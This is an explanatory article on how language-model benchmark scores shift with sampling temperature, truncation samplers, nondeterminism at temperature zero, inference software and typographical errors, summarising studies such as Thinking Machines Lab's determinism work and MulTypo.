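The software and reduced-precision weights probably did not cause the collapse, at least for Llama-3.2-3B. La Rosa ran the main test in llama.cpp, with weights stored at reduced precision so that the models would fit on a consumer graphics card. In a check with different software and full 16-bit weights, Llama-3.2-3B lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 38 and 37 in the main test.

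### When truncation samplers help

If senseless tokens cause the collapse, discarding them before the draw should prevent it. La Rosa tested four truncation samplers on ten of the models, each at the setting that its inventors or early users had chosen. These are the MMLU-Pro scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of weight precision:

| Sampler | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
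| Top-p, 0.95 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 |
| Top-k, 40 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| Top-nσ, 1.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Top-p, 0.95, applied before temperature | 50.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |

Greedy decoding scored 54.0. At temperature 1.3, top-nσ recovered nearly all the accuracy that plain sampling had lost, while top-p recovered little unless it was applied before temperature. As in the earlier three-token example, top-p keeps more unlikely tokens once a high temperature has raised their probabilities. Top-k keeps 40 tokens even where only one makes sense, and a higher temperature makes the other 39 more likely.

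Every sampler improved every fragile model tested at a temperature of 1.3. With the best sampler for each model and task, accuracy returned to within six points of its level at 0.7, although La Rosa chose the best sampler after seeing the results. The table is not a ranking of samplers, because a stricter setting might have helped top-p or top-k, and the best sampler varied between models.

The robust models gained almost nothing from alternative samplers at ordinary temperatures. In 96 comparisons on six of these models at 0.7 and 1.0, no sampler beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points. The upper confidence bound on the largest gain was 9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The papers that introduced min-p and top-nσ reported their gains at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where all three models in La Rosa's wider test had collapsed or were about to. Someone who uses a model at 0.7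 to answer factual questions has little reason to expect the same improvement.

A tester without an answer key can look for fragility by checking whether more replies hit the token limit or omit the final-answer sentence at temperature 1.3 than at 0.7. Those two rates separated the fragile models from the robust ones in every run La Rosa made. Lowering a fragile model's temperature works about as well as adding a sampler.

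### Why other tests find little effect

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), an early and often cited study, found no effect of temperature between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems, according to La Rosa. The accuracy of most of the fragile models collapsed only above that range.

A newer test covers the same range. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, for example, and others as 27 August. A model achieved complete recall if it gave both accounts and no wrong one, and partial recall if it gave only one. The researchers ran four models at temperatures of 0 and 1 with everything else the same:

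| Model | Complete recall at 0 | Complete recall at 1 | Partial recall at 0 | Partial recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 58.2% | 58.7% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model. Partial recall changed more, but by at most 1.6 points.

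Short answers probably don't explain this stability. The prompt limited answers to three sentences, but the models normally reasoned at length before answering in this test, so they probably generated far more text than that. Truncation may have helped keep some of them stable. The researchers' usual settings for the Qwen and Gemma models include both top-p and top-k, which would have removed most unlikely tokens at either temperature. GPT-OSS-120B normally ran without truncation and was just as stable, so a temperature of 1 seems to be safe for that model on this task.

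Some models lose accuracy even at temperatures below 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1,000 tasks in a full run. The models wrote Python code to simulate mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, from written descriptions, and a program compared each simulation with an expert's version. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, while the other four did worse as temperature rose when they weren't reasoning first. Ministral-3-14B's accuracy fell the most, from 54% to 42%. By Miller's formula, that drop is more than five standard errors, though the tasks were variations on 50 templates and so were less independent than the formula assumes.

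Raising the temperature can make a model's code less accurate well before the output turns to gibberish, because a single wrong function argument can break a simulation. Multiple-choice questions are more forgiving, since a model can write a clumsy sentence and still pick the right letter.

In the mechanics test, GPT-OSS-20B did better at higher temperatures with reasoning effort set to "medium" but worse with it set to "low". Gerstmayr and colleagues treat this improvement as common knowledge about reasoning models, but their temperature test included only one example. The improvement may occur because text generated at very low temperatures tends to repeat itself, and a long chain of reasoning has more chances to get stuck in a loop. In La Rosa's small check of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 56% at temperature 0.7 to 46% at 1.3 on 25 MMLU-Pro questions. The two results are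 compatible if reasoning models do best at a moderate temperature, between greedy decoding and the range where text becomes incoherent.

These studies disagree mostly because they tested different temperature ranges. Many models' accuracy barely changes between 0 and 1, but losses become common above 1 and eventually severe. Even between 0 and 1, the effect varies by model. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% with greedy decoding to 40% at 1.0, while Gemma-3-12B rose from 61% to 67%. Accuracy is also more likely to fall when outputs are long or when a small error is enough to make an answer wrong. A claim that temperature doesn't matter should therefore specify at least the temperature range, model and task.

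All of these tests scored correctness rather than variety, which is the usual reason for raising the temperature in creative writing. A novelist can learn from them the temperatures at which a model stops making sense, but not whether its stories get more varied or better before that point.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Some companies have restricted or removed the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts requests that set temperature or top-p, or ask for log probabilities, only when reasoning effort is "none", the default. At any other effort level, these requests return an error, so testers can't use log-likelihood scoring on GPT-5.2 while it reasons. Older GPT-5 models, such as GPT-5 mini, always reject these requests.

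Anthropic restricted its models' sampling settings in stages. In 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default return an error on Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026, and on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. According to the same notes, these settings can also cause errors on Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts them, since a note from November covers requests that change them.

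The setting developers now adjust is effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that reasoning is always on in that model and that effort controls its depth, but it doesn't mention temperature.

When a service rejects a request because it sets a temperature, the error alerts the tester. In Cursor's *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the code editor's support forum, staff traced failed requests to their own software, which was still sending a temperature. Other services drop the setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells users that it will ignore temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7. Someone who tested that model there at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be running the default three times,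 and could easily report that temperature has no effect.

A published temperature may therefore differ from the one the model used. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for the models they reached through an API, a programming interface for sending requests to a company's servers. Their main test included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic's own API rejects that value for both, so they probably ran at the default. The temperature listed for these two models in the main results may therefore be wrong. The temperature comparison is unaffected because it used four open-weight models.

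One way to check is to send the same prompt many times at 0 and again at 1. If the replies vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably isn't reaching the model. (Replies at 0 can differ slightly even when it is.)

Fixed settings also complicate comparisons between models. In the main mechanics results, the open-weight models mostly ran at temperature zero, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 ran at their default settings. Opus 4.8 scored 91% and the best open-weight model 82%. The researchers couldn't have set Opus 4.8 to zero, but they could also have run the open-weight models at their default settings, as their developers intended.

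When a model doesn't accept a temperature, testers can't use greedy decoding to reduce random variation, so they need to run each item several times and average the results. They should also report the reasoning effort level, which can matter far more than temperature. In the recall test, changing the temperature moved GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 0.2 points, while allowing more reasoning raised it by 13 points.

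## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt sent twice at temperature zero can return two different texts, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

The output can vary because the logits can differ slightly between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows this for GPT-4.1, whose log probabilities kept fluctuating over two weeks of requests with the same one-letter prompt, "x".

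### Rounded sums and nearly tied tokens

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

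Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. In BF16, adding the numbers in this order gives about 1.008, but the result is exactly 1 if the 1 comes second. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A model's logits come from a long series of such sums, which a graphics chip (GPU) divides among many small processors called cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the order of addition is normally fixed for a given workload, but that the workload changes. It reports that when a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. The post disputes a common explanation for the variation, also given by Yuan and colleagues,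 that the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user's logits can change with other people's traffic even though none of their text enters the user's prompt.

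These differences are tiny and rarely matter when one token is much more likely than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

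The lead in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of ln(49.75 / 43.91), or 0.125. For numbers between 16 and 32, that is one rounding step in BF16. If the logits were in that range, changing one of them by a single step was enough to turn the six-point lead into a tie. As with a random draw, every token after the changed one can then differ too.

### A thousand replies about Richard Feynman

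Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two replies picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged where the model gave Feynman's birthplace. It wrote "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 must have come from later splits.

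The researchers then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the software splits a given sum the same way whatever the batch size. For attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, they fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 tokens, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 replies were identical.

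The fix made generation slower. In a separate test on one GPU, the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with the standard software. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention routine, so even the faster version produced 38% fewer replies per second than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, another program for running models, later the same month. *GYROval* estimates that such options reduce throughput by about a third and notes that hosted services don't currently guarantee repeatable output. Even with the fix, a different GPU or software version can produce a different text.

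### How much scores move

Two different texts can contain the same answer, so the effect on scores needs its own measurement. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The standard deviations of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, were:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
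|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two, which gave them many more chances to reach a near tie. On MATH-500, more than 90% of the first model's replies diverged at some point in BF16, but its score varied by only about a point. Most of the divergences must have left the result unchanged or cancelled each other out. AIME has only 30 problems, so the score changes a lot when a few answers switch between right and wrong.

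In FP32, only 2.2% of that model's MATH-500 replies diverged, but the format doubles memory use and running time. Averaging also gives a steadier score. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results, the first model's BF16 score varied by 1.7 points between set-ups, compared with 9.2 points for a single greedy run.

### The same model in different software

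The software that loads a model and generates its text can also change the score. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, ran three small instruction-tuned models in five such frameworks on six benchmarks. Their baseline was the Hugging Face Transformers library, called directly. Under greedy decoding, the other four frameworks moved the models' scores by these average amounts, in points:

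| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Rounding probably explains little of this. LangChain used the same copy of each model as the baseline, and Masoudian and colleagues attribute Llama's 4.9-point change to the way LangChain handles the prompt. That change is an effect of prompt format, but a tester who looked only at the question would miss it. Ollama used converted weights and its own template and tokenizer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

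Masoudian and colleagues attribute Qwen's change in vLLM to differences in arithmetic. The repetition penalty, a setting similar to the penalties in the InstructGPT study, could also explain it. By default, the baseline applied this penalty to Qwen but not to Llama or Gemma, while vLLM applied it to none of them. The penalty isn't among the settings listed for the greedy runs. If the defaults stayed on, this difference would explain why only Qwen's scores changed noticeably in vLLM.

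Under greedy decoding, the variance between frameworks was 39% of what it was when each framework used its default settings. That percentage depends heavily on the defaults, which varied widely. For example, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens, while Ollama had no limit. The study made only one greedy run per framework, so it did not measure how much each framework varies from run to run.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, repeated their greedy runs twelve times for each combination of model, benchmark and software. They gave every program the same formatted prompt and sent one request at a time. With most programs, the science, mathematics and coding scores were identical across the twelve runs, as the batch-size explanation predicts. With vLLM they often varied, and one model's scores on one science benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Something other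 than batch size must therefore contribute to the variation.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of GSM8K problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, the largest gap between programs. Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to numerical differences and partly to default settings that a tester could correct.

People who use an open-weight model through a hosted service may not know which software runs it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), two services ran gpt-oss-120b as a judge with identical prompts and greedy decoding, and their verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases.

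### Repeated marking and reviewing

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to 1,151 physics questions at temperature zero. Most questions were worth one or two marks. Between 89% and 93% of the answers received the same mark in all five runs, depending on whether the model was given a correct solution, a false one or none. Most changes were by a single mark.

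Essay marks were much less stable. The model marked 60 scripts of five short essays each, six times under each set of instructions. No script received the same total every time. The standard deviation for a script averaged about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals varied by up to 15. Three of the six runs used a second provider, whose marks differed by about 2 on average, but this explains little of the spread. A mark out of 100 also has more room to change than a mark out of two.

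In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find faults in 13 engineering requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. Experts had identified about 30 faults. Across 100 runs at temperature zero, the model found a median of 35% of them, but individual runs found from 20% to 50%. Two teams that each ran the review once could have formed very different impressions of the model.

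The range was also 20% to 50% at a temperature of 1.0. Shefa and colleagues conclude that a low temperature doesn't make the reviews deterministic. However, they accessed the model through OpenRouter, so the ranges could also match because the temperature setting never took effect. The study is good evidence that the reviews were unstable, but weaker evidence that they vary at temperature zero.

### Measuring the noise floor before comparing prompts

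If a score changes when the prompt stays the same, some of the change that follows a rewording would have happened anyway. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both kinds of change at temperature zero. When GPT-4o mini received the same prompt repeatedly, about 24% of its outputs were distinct, compared with 57% when the researchers altered the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. A tester who ran only the altered prompts would have attributed all the variation to the alterations.

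The same caution applies to benchmark scores. In *RCScore*, changing an instruction's sentence form moved greedy AIME scores by 10 points for three of the smaller Qwen models. On the same benchmark, the scores of the two non-reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested had standard deviations of about 1.8 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of four runs of one prompt would differ by about 3.7 points on average. The prompts therefore probably caused the 10-point gaps, but noise alone could easily explain a gap of one problem, or 3.3 points.

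For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same calculation gives an expected gap of 19 points, enough to hide most of the reported wording effects. These figures are rough, because noise may be greater across twelve set-ups than on one machine. They still show that a tester has to measure the noise floor by repeating an unchanged prompt under the test conditions, rather than use a figure from another model or service. It also helps to keep the software the same throughout, as La Rosa did in the main temperature tests.

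### Repeatable, correct and representative answers

A repeatable answer isn't necessarily right. In the physics study, DeepSeek's essay rankings correlated at about 0.85 between runs, but only at about 0.1 with the human ranking. The human markers barely agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so the low correlation with their ranking doesn't prove that the model's ranking was worse than theirs.

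A greedy answer can also misrepresent how a model behaves when it samples. Miller advised against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and *GYROval* quotes figures from a true/false example. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If a tester samples many answers to each question and averages them, the question scores have a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding scores a question 1 if the model's chance is above one half and 0 if it is below, which raises the variance to 1/4. More runs can't reduce that variance, so the tester would need more questions.

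The average score can shift too. If the model's chance of answering correctly varies between questions, and each chance is common in proportion to its size (0.8 is twice as common as 0.4), the model is right 2/3 of the time when it samples and 3/4 of the time under greedy decoding. The greedy score is accurate for someone who uses the model at temperature zero, but too high for someone who uses it at a temperature of 1.

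Software that always returns the same text for the same prompt makes it easier to compare two particular prompts, because any difference in the output must come from the prompts. But the tester still chose one of many wordings that ask for the same thing, so each greedy output is a single sample from the outputs those wordings could produce. If two options are nearly tied, greedy decoding returns the same one every time, so rerunning the original prompt would never reveal that a slight rewording could make it return the other.

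## What spelling errors do to a model

Like a rewording, a spelling error changes the tokens in a prompt, but it also removes information. When someone types "develoment", the model has to infer the intended word from the remaining letters and the rest of the text.

### How a typo breaks up a word

A tokenizer usually cuts a misspelled word into several pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives examples for "development", which is normally one token. The paper mainly used Meta's Llama 2. It has no example of a replaced letter, so the last row below comes from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), which used the tokenizer of BERT, an early Google language model.

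| Edit | Intended word | Typed word | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | development | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| Deletion | development | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Insertion | development | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |
| Replacement | nature | natuee | nat, ue, e |

Different models can split the same typo into different tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Both tokenizers store the correct spelling, "doctor", as one token.

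Models can often recover a word that has been broken into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues took one-token words from Wikipedia text and broke them up by either splitting the correct spelling at random, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", or adding a typo. At each layer of Llama2-7B, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. If the closest vector belonged to the original word, they counted the word as recovered.

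When words were split into pieces, the model recovered 93% of the correctly spelled ones in at least one layer, but only 66% of the misspelled ones. Splitting a word therefore does little damage by itself, and misspelling it does more. The 66% may understate what the model can do, because at the last piece of a word it has seen only the text up to that point, and later words can still make the meaning clear.

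Altıntaş and colleagues tested the tokenizer's role more directly by training fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenizers. One used ByT5's tokenizer, which treats each byte (a single letter, in English) as a token, so a typo can't break a familiar token into smaller ones. On English spelling mistakes, this model lost 6% of its original accuracy, compared with an average of 14% for all fourteen. On a mixed set of keyboard slips, scanning errors and missing spaces, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. The test had only 40 basic English questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that broken tokens cause only part of the lost accuracy.

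### MulTypo: typos based on a keyboard

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. It uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. The tester chooses a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. A 50-word question gets five typos at a rate of 10%. For each typo, the program takes these steps:

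1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one.
2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and it favours later letters because people seldom mistype the start of a word.
3. It picks an edit. Replacements, deletions and swaps each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertions have 15.25%. A replacement uses the key directly to the left or right of the correct one. A swap involves two neighbouring letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
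4. It checks that the edit is valid, then halves the word's chance of being picked again.

The program leaves numbers alone, including words such as "three", because changing them could change the correct answer. A word can receive more than one typo, so a rate of 70% may misspell fewer than 70% of the words.

Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the sentences looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in every language tested except Arabic.

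Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with and without instruction tuning. The five tasks were reading comprehension, general-knowledge questions, school mathematics, translation, and language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added typos to the test items, but not to the instructions, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

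Averaged over languages, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45% at a 10% typo rate. In mathematics, their scores fell from about 40% with correct spelling to 27% at the 70% rate, and the Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate. Typos affected language inference less. Qwen's score hardly changed at the 10% rate, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm when a task requires reasoning or a generated answer.

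The test may exaggerate this difference because guessing gets about a third of the language inference items right but almost none of the mathematics problems, which leaves a model fewer points to lose on inference. Between the 10% and 70% rates, Gemma-3-4B fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% in mathematics. It lost more than half of its lead over guessing on inference, but 28% of its mathematics score.

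The researchers also limited mathematics replies to 200 tokens, but the median reply to similar problems in La Rosa's temperature test was 212 tokens. The limit may therefore have cut off many answers, and it would have cut off more if typos made replies longer.

### Why larger models and more examples didn't solve the problem

Larger models scored higher with and without typos, but they still lost accuracy. The instruction-tuned models' losses at the 10% rate, as a share of the score with correct spelling and in points, were:

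| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, the percentage loss shrank with size mainly because the larger models started from higher scores. The largest Gemma lost about as many points as the smallest, possibly because a larger model answers more of the hard questions correctly, but with less confidence. Models are more likely to change their answers when they are unsure, as *ProSA* found with rewording.

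Worked examples in the prompt didn't reduce the effect of typos either. Zhao and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. For Gemma and Qwen, up to three examples raised the scores, but the gap between correctly spelled and misspelled items stayed nearly the same. The examples had typos at the same rate as the items and came with correct answers, so they showed the model how to answer misspelled questions. They probably didn't narrow the gap because examples show what kind of answer to give but don't help the model work out which word a user meant to type.

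The losses also varied by language. At the 10% rate, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma's English score rose from 56.4 to 57.5. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so a change of about a point may be noise. The researchers used the software's default sampling settings and didn't report repeated runs, which would have shown how large the noise was.

### Keyboard slips, random letters and people's own errors

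To compare synthetic typos with natural ones, Zhao and colleagues used WikiTypos, a collection of real edits from Wikipedia's revision history. They inserted these errors into the same tasks and also tried random edits that ignored the keyboard. Gemma-3-4B's scores in English, German, French and Hindi included the following:

| Type of error | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 40% | Mathematics, 70% | Reading, 10% | Reading, 40% | Reading, 70% |
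|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

Across all five tasks and three rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of 15 comparisons. MulTypo was therefore usually the mildest of the three, although the paper describes its effect as generally between those of the other two. Results based on MulTypo may understate the harm from natural errors, but the Wikipedia edits are an imperfect standard because some replace a word with one of a different meaning.

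The large gap between random edits and MulTypo in mathematics may not be due to MulTypo's keyboard-based typos. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, but the paper doesn't specify whether the random edits did too. If they altered numbers, the correct answers to some problems would have changed.

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison. It tested five instruction-tuned models on six English benchmarks, leaving numbers unchanged throughout. One condition replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and another replaced the same number with random letters. Scores fell by 3.1 points with neighbouring letters and 3.6 with random ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, so a realistic choice of wrong letter seems to matter little when everything else is equal.

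Besides making keyboard slips, people misspell words they don't know how to spell, often by writing down what they hear. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) generates these phonetic misspellings separately from random errors. Common misspellings could be easier for a model than rare ones because they appeared in its training data. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web text may even store "teh" as a single token.

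### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that deal with misspelled words. They studied ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions for which it gave the correct word with the most confidence, so every model started at 100% accuracy.

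They then ranked the tokens in each definition by their influence on the answer and inserted a random letter or digit into the most important ones. With two typos, "a young swan" became "a youneg s5wan".

A neuron in this study is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and its activation is the number it outputs. To find neurons that responded to the typo and not just to the extra tokens, the researchers added a control with correct spelling but the same number of tokens. If the typo turned "young" into "you" and "neg", for example, the control might split it into "y" and "oung". The score for neuron n was

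Δ_n = s_n(typo) − max( s_n(correct), s_n(split) )

where s_n is the neuron's average activation on each version of the text. A high score means that the neuron was more active with typos than with either correctly spelled version. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama and Qwen had more in the late ones.

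They switched these neurons off by setting their outputs to zero, which changed accuracy as follows in six of the models:

| Model | Correct spelling | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% → 73% | 69% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 83% | 94% → 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% → 84% | 92% → 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% → 93% | 96% → 85% |

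Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect on most models, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But in seven of the ten models, switching off the selected neurons lowered scores at least as much with correct spelling as with a typo, so these neurons aren't devoted to repairing typos. The other three, all Qwen models, lost more points on misspelled text. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

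The evidence on attention heads is weaker. An attention head is a component that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. With typos in the text, some heads spread their attention more evenly, which could help the model use the wider context. Switching off the 1.5% of heads that changed most lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on misspelled text to 75%, compared with 80% for random heads. In Gemma 2 27B, however, switching off random heads did far more harm, leaving accuracy at 33%, compared with 67% for the heads that changed most. In the Llama models, switching off either group left accuracy at 18% or less. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the results may depend heavily on which random heads they picked.

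With one corrupted token, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 69% to 96%. It fell further as the researchers corrupted up to 16 tokens, though larger models generally stayed more accurate. Size helped more here than in Zhao and colleagues' study, perhaps because each model was tested only on questions it already answered with confidence. The researchers call 16 typos unrealistic, since many dictionary definitions have fewer than 16 words.

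### What decides how much a typo costs

A typo rate is hard to interpret without its unit. In MulTypo, a 10% rate means one typo for every ten words. If a program instead changes each letter with a probability of 10%, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of containing an error, and a ten-letter word has a 65% chance. Two studies could both report a rate of 10% even though one misspelled about four times as many words as the other.

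The harm isn't proportional to the error rate either. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed level until about 12% of words had an error and then dropped, by as much as 40 points on GSM8K when every word had one. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar (60 and 50 per 100 words). A reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter but may not recognise it with three.

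The effect of a spelling error also depends on the kind of edit. Hu and colleagues found that replacing a letter lowered scores by 5 to 6% of their original value, swapping two letters by 2.8% and doubling a letter by 1.4%. The last two edits keep all the original letters. Replacement also lowered InstructGPT's scores the most when Bhavya and colleagues misspelled the concept names in their analogy prompts. Across all the changes Hu and colleagues made to the input, including imitations of dictated speech, scores fell more when fewer of the original tokens survived. But a swap breaks up a one-token word just as a replacement does, so keeping the original letters probably helps too.

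Which word is misspelled can matter more than the number of errors. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested this on film reviews that BERT had to classify as positive or negative. One typo in the most informative word reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. One typo in the least informative word reduced it only to 91.7%, and ten typos in the least informative words reduced it to 83.9%. BERT is much smaller and older than current chat models, so the sizes of these losses won't carry over. The choice of word should still matter, because a model needs a word like "dreadful" to classify a review but can usually do without "the".

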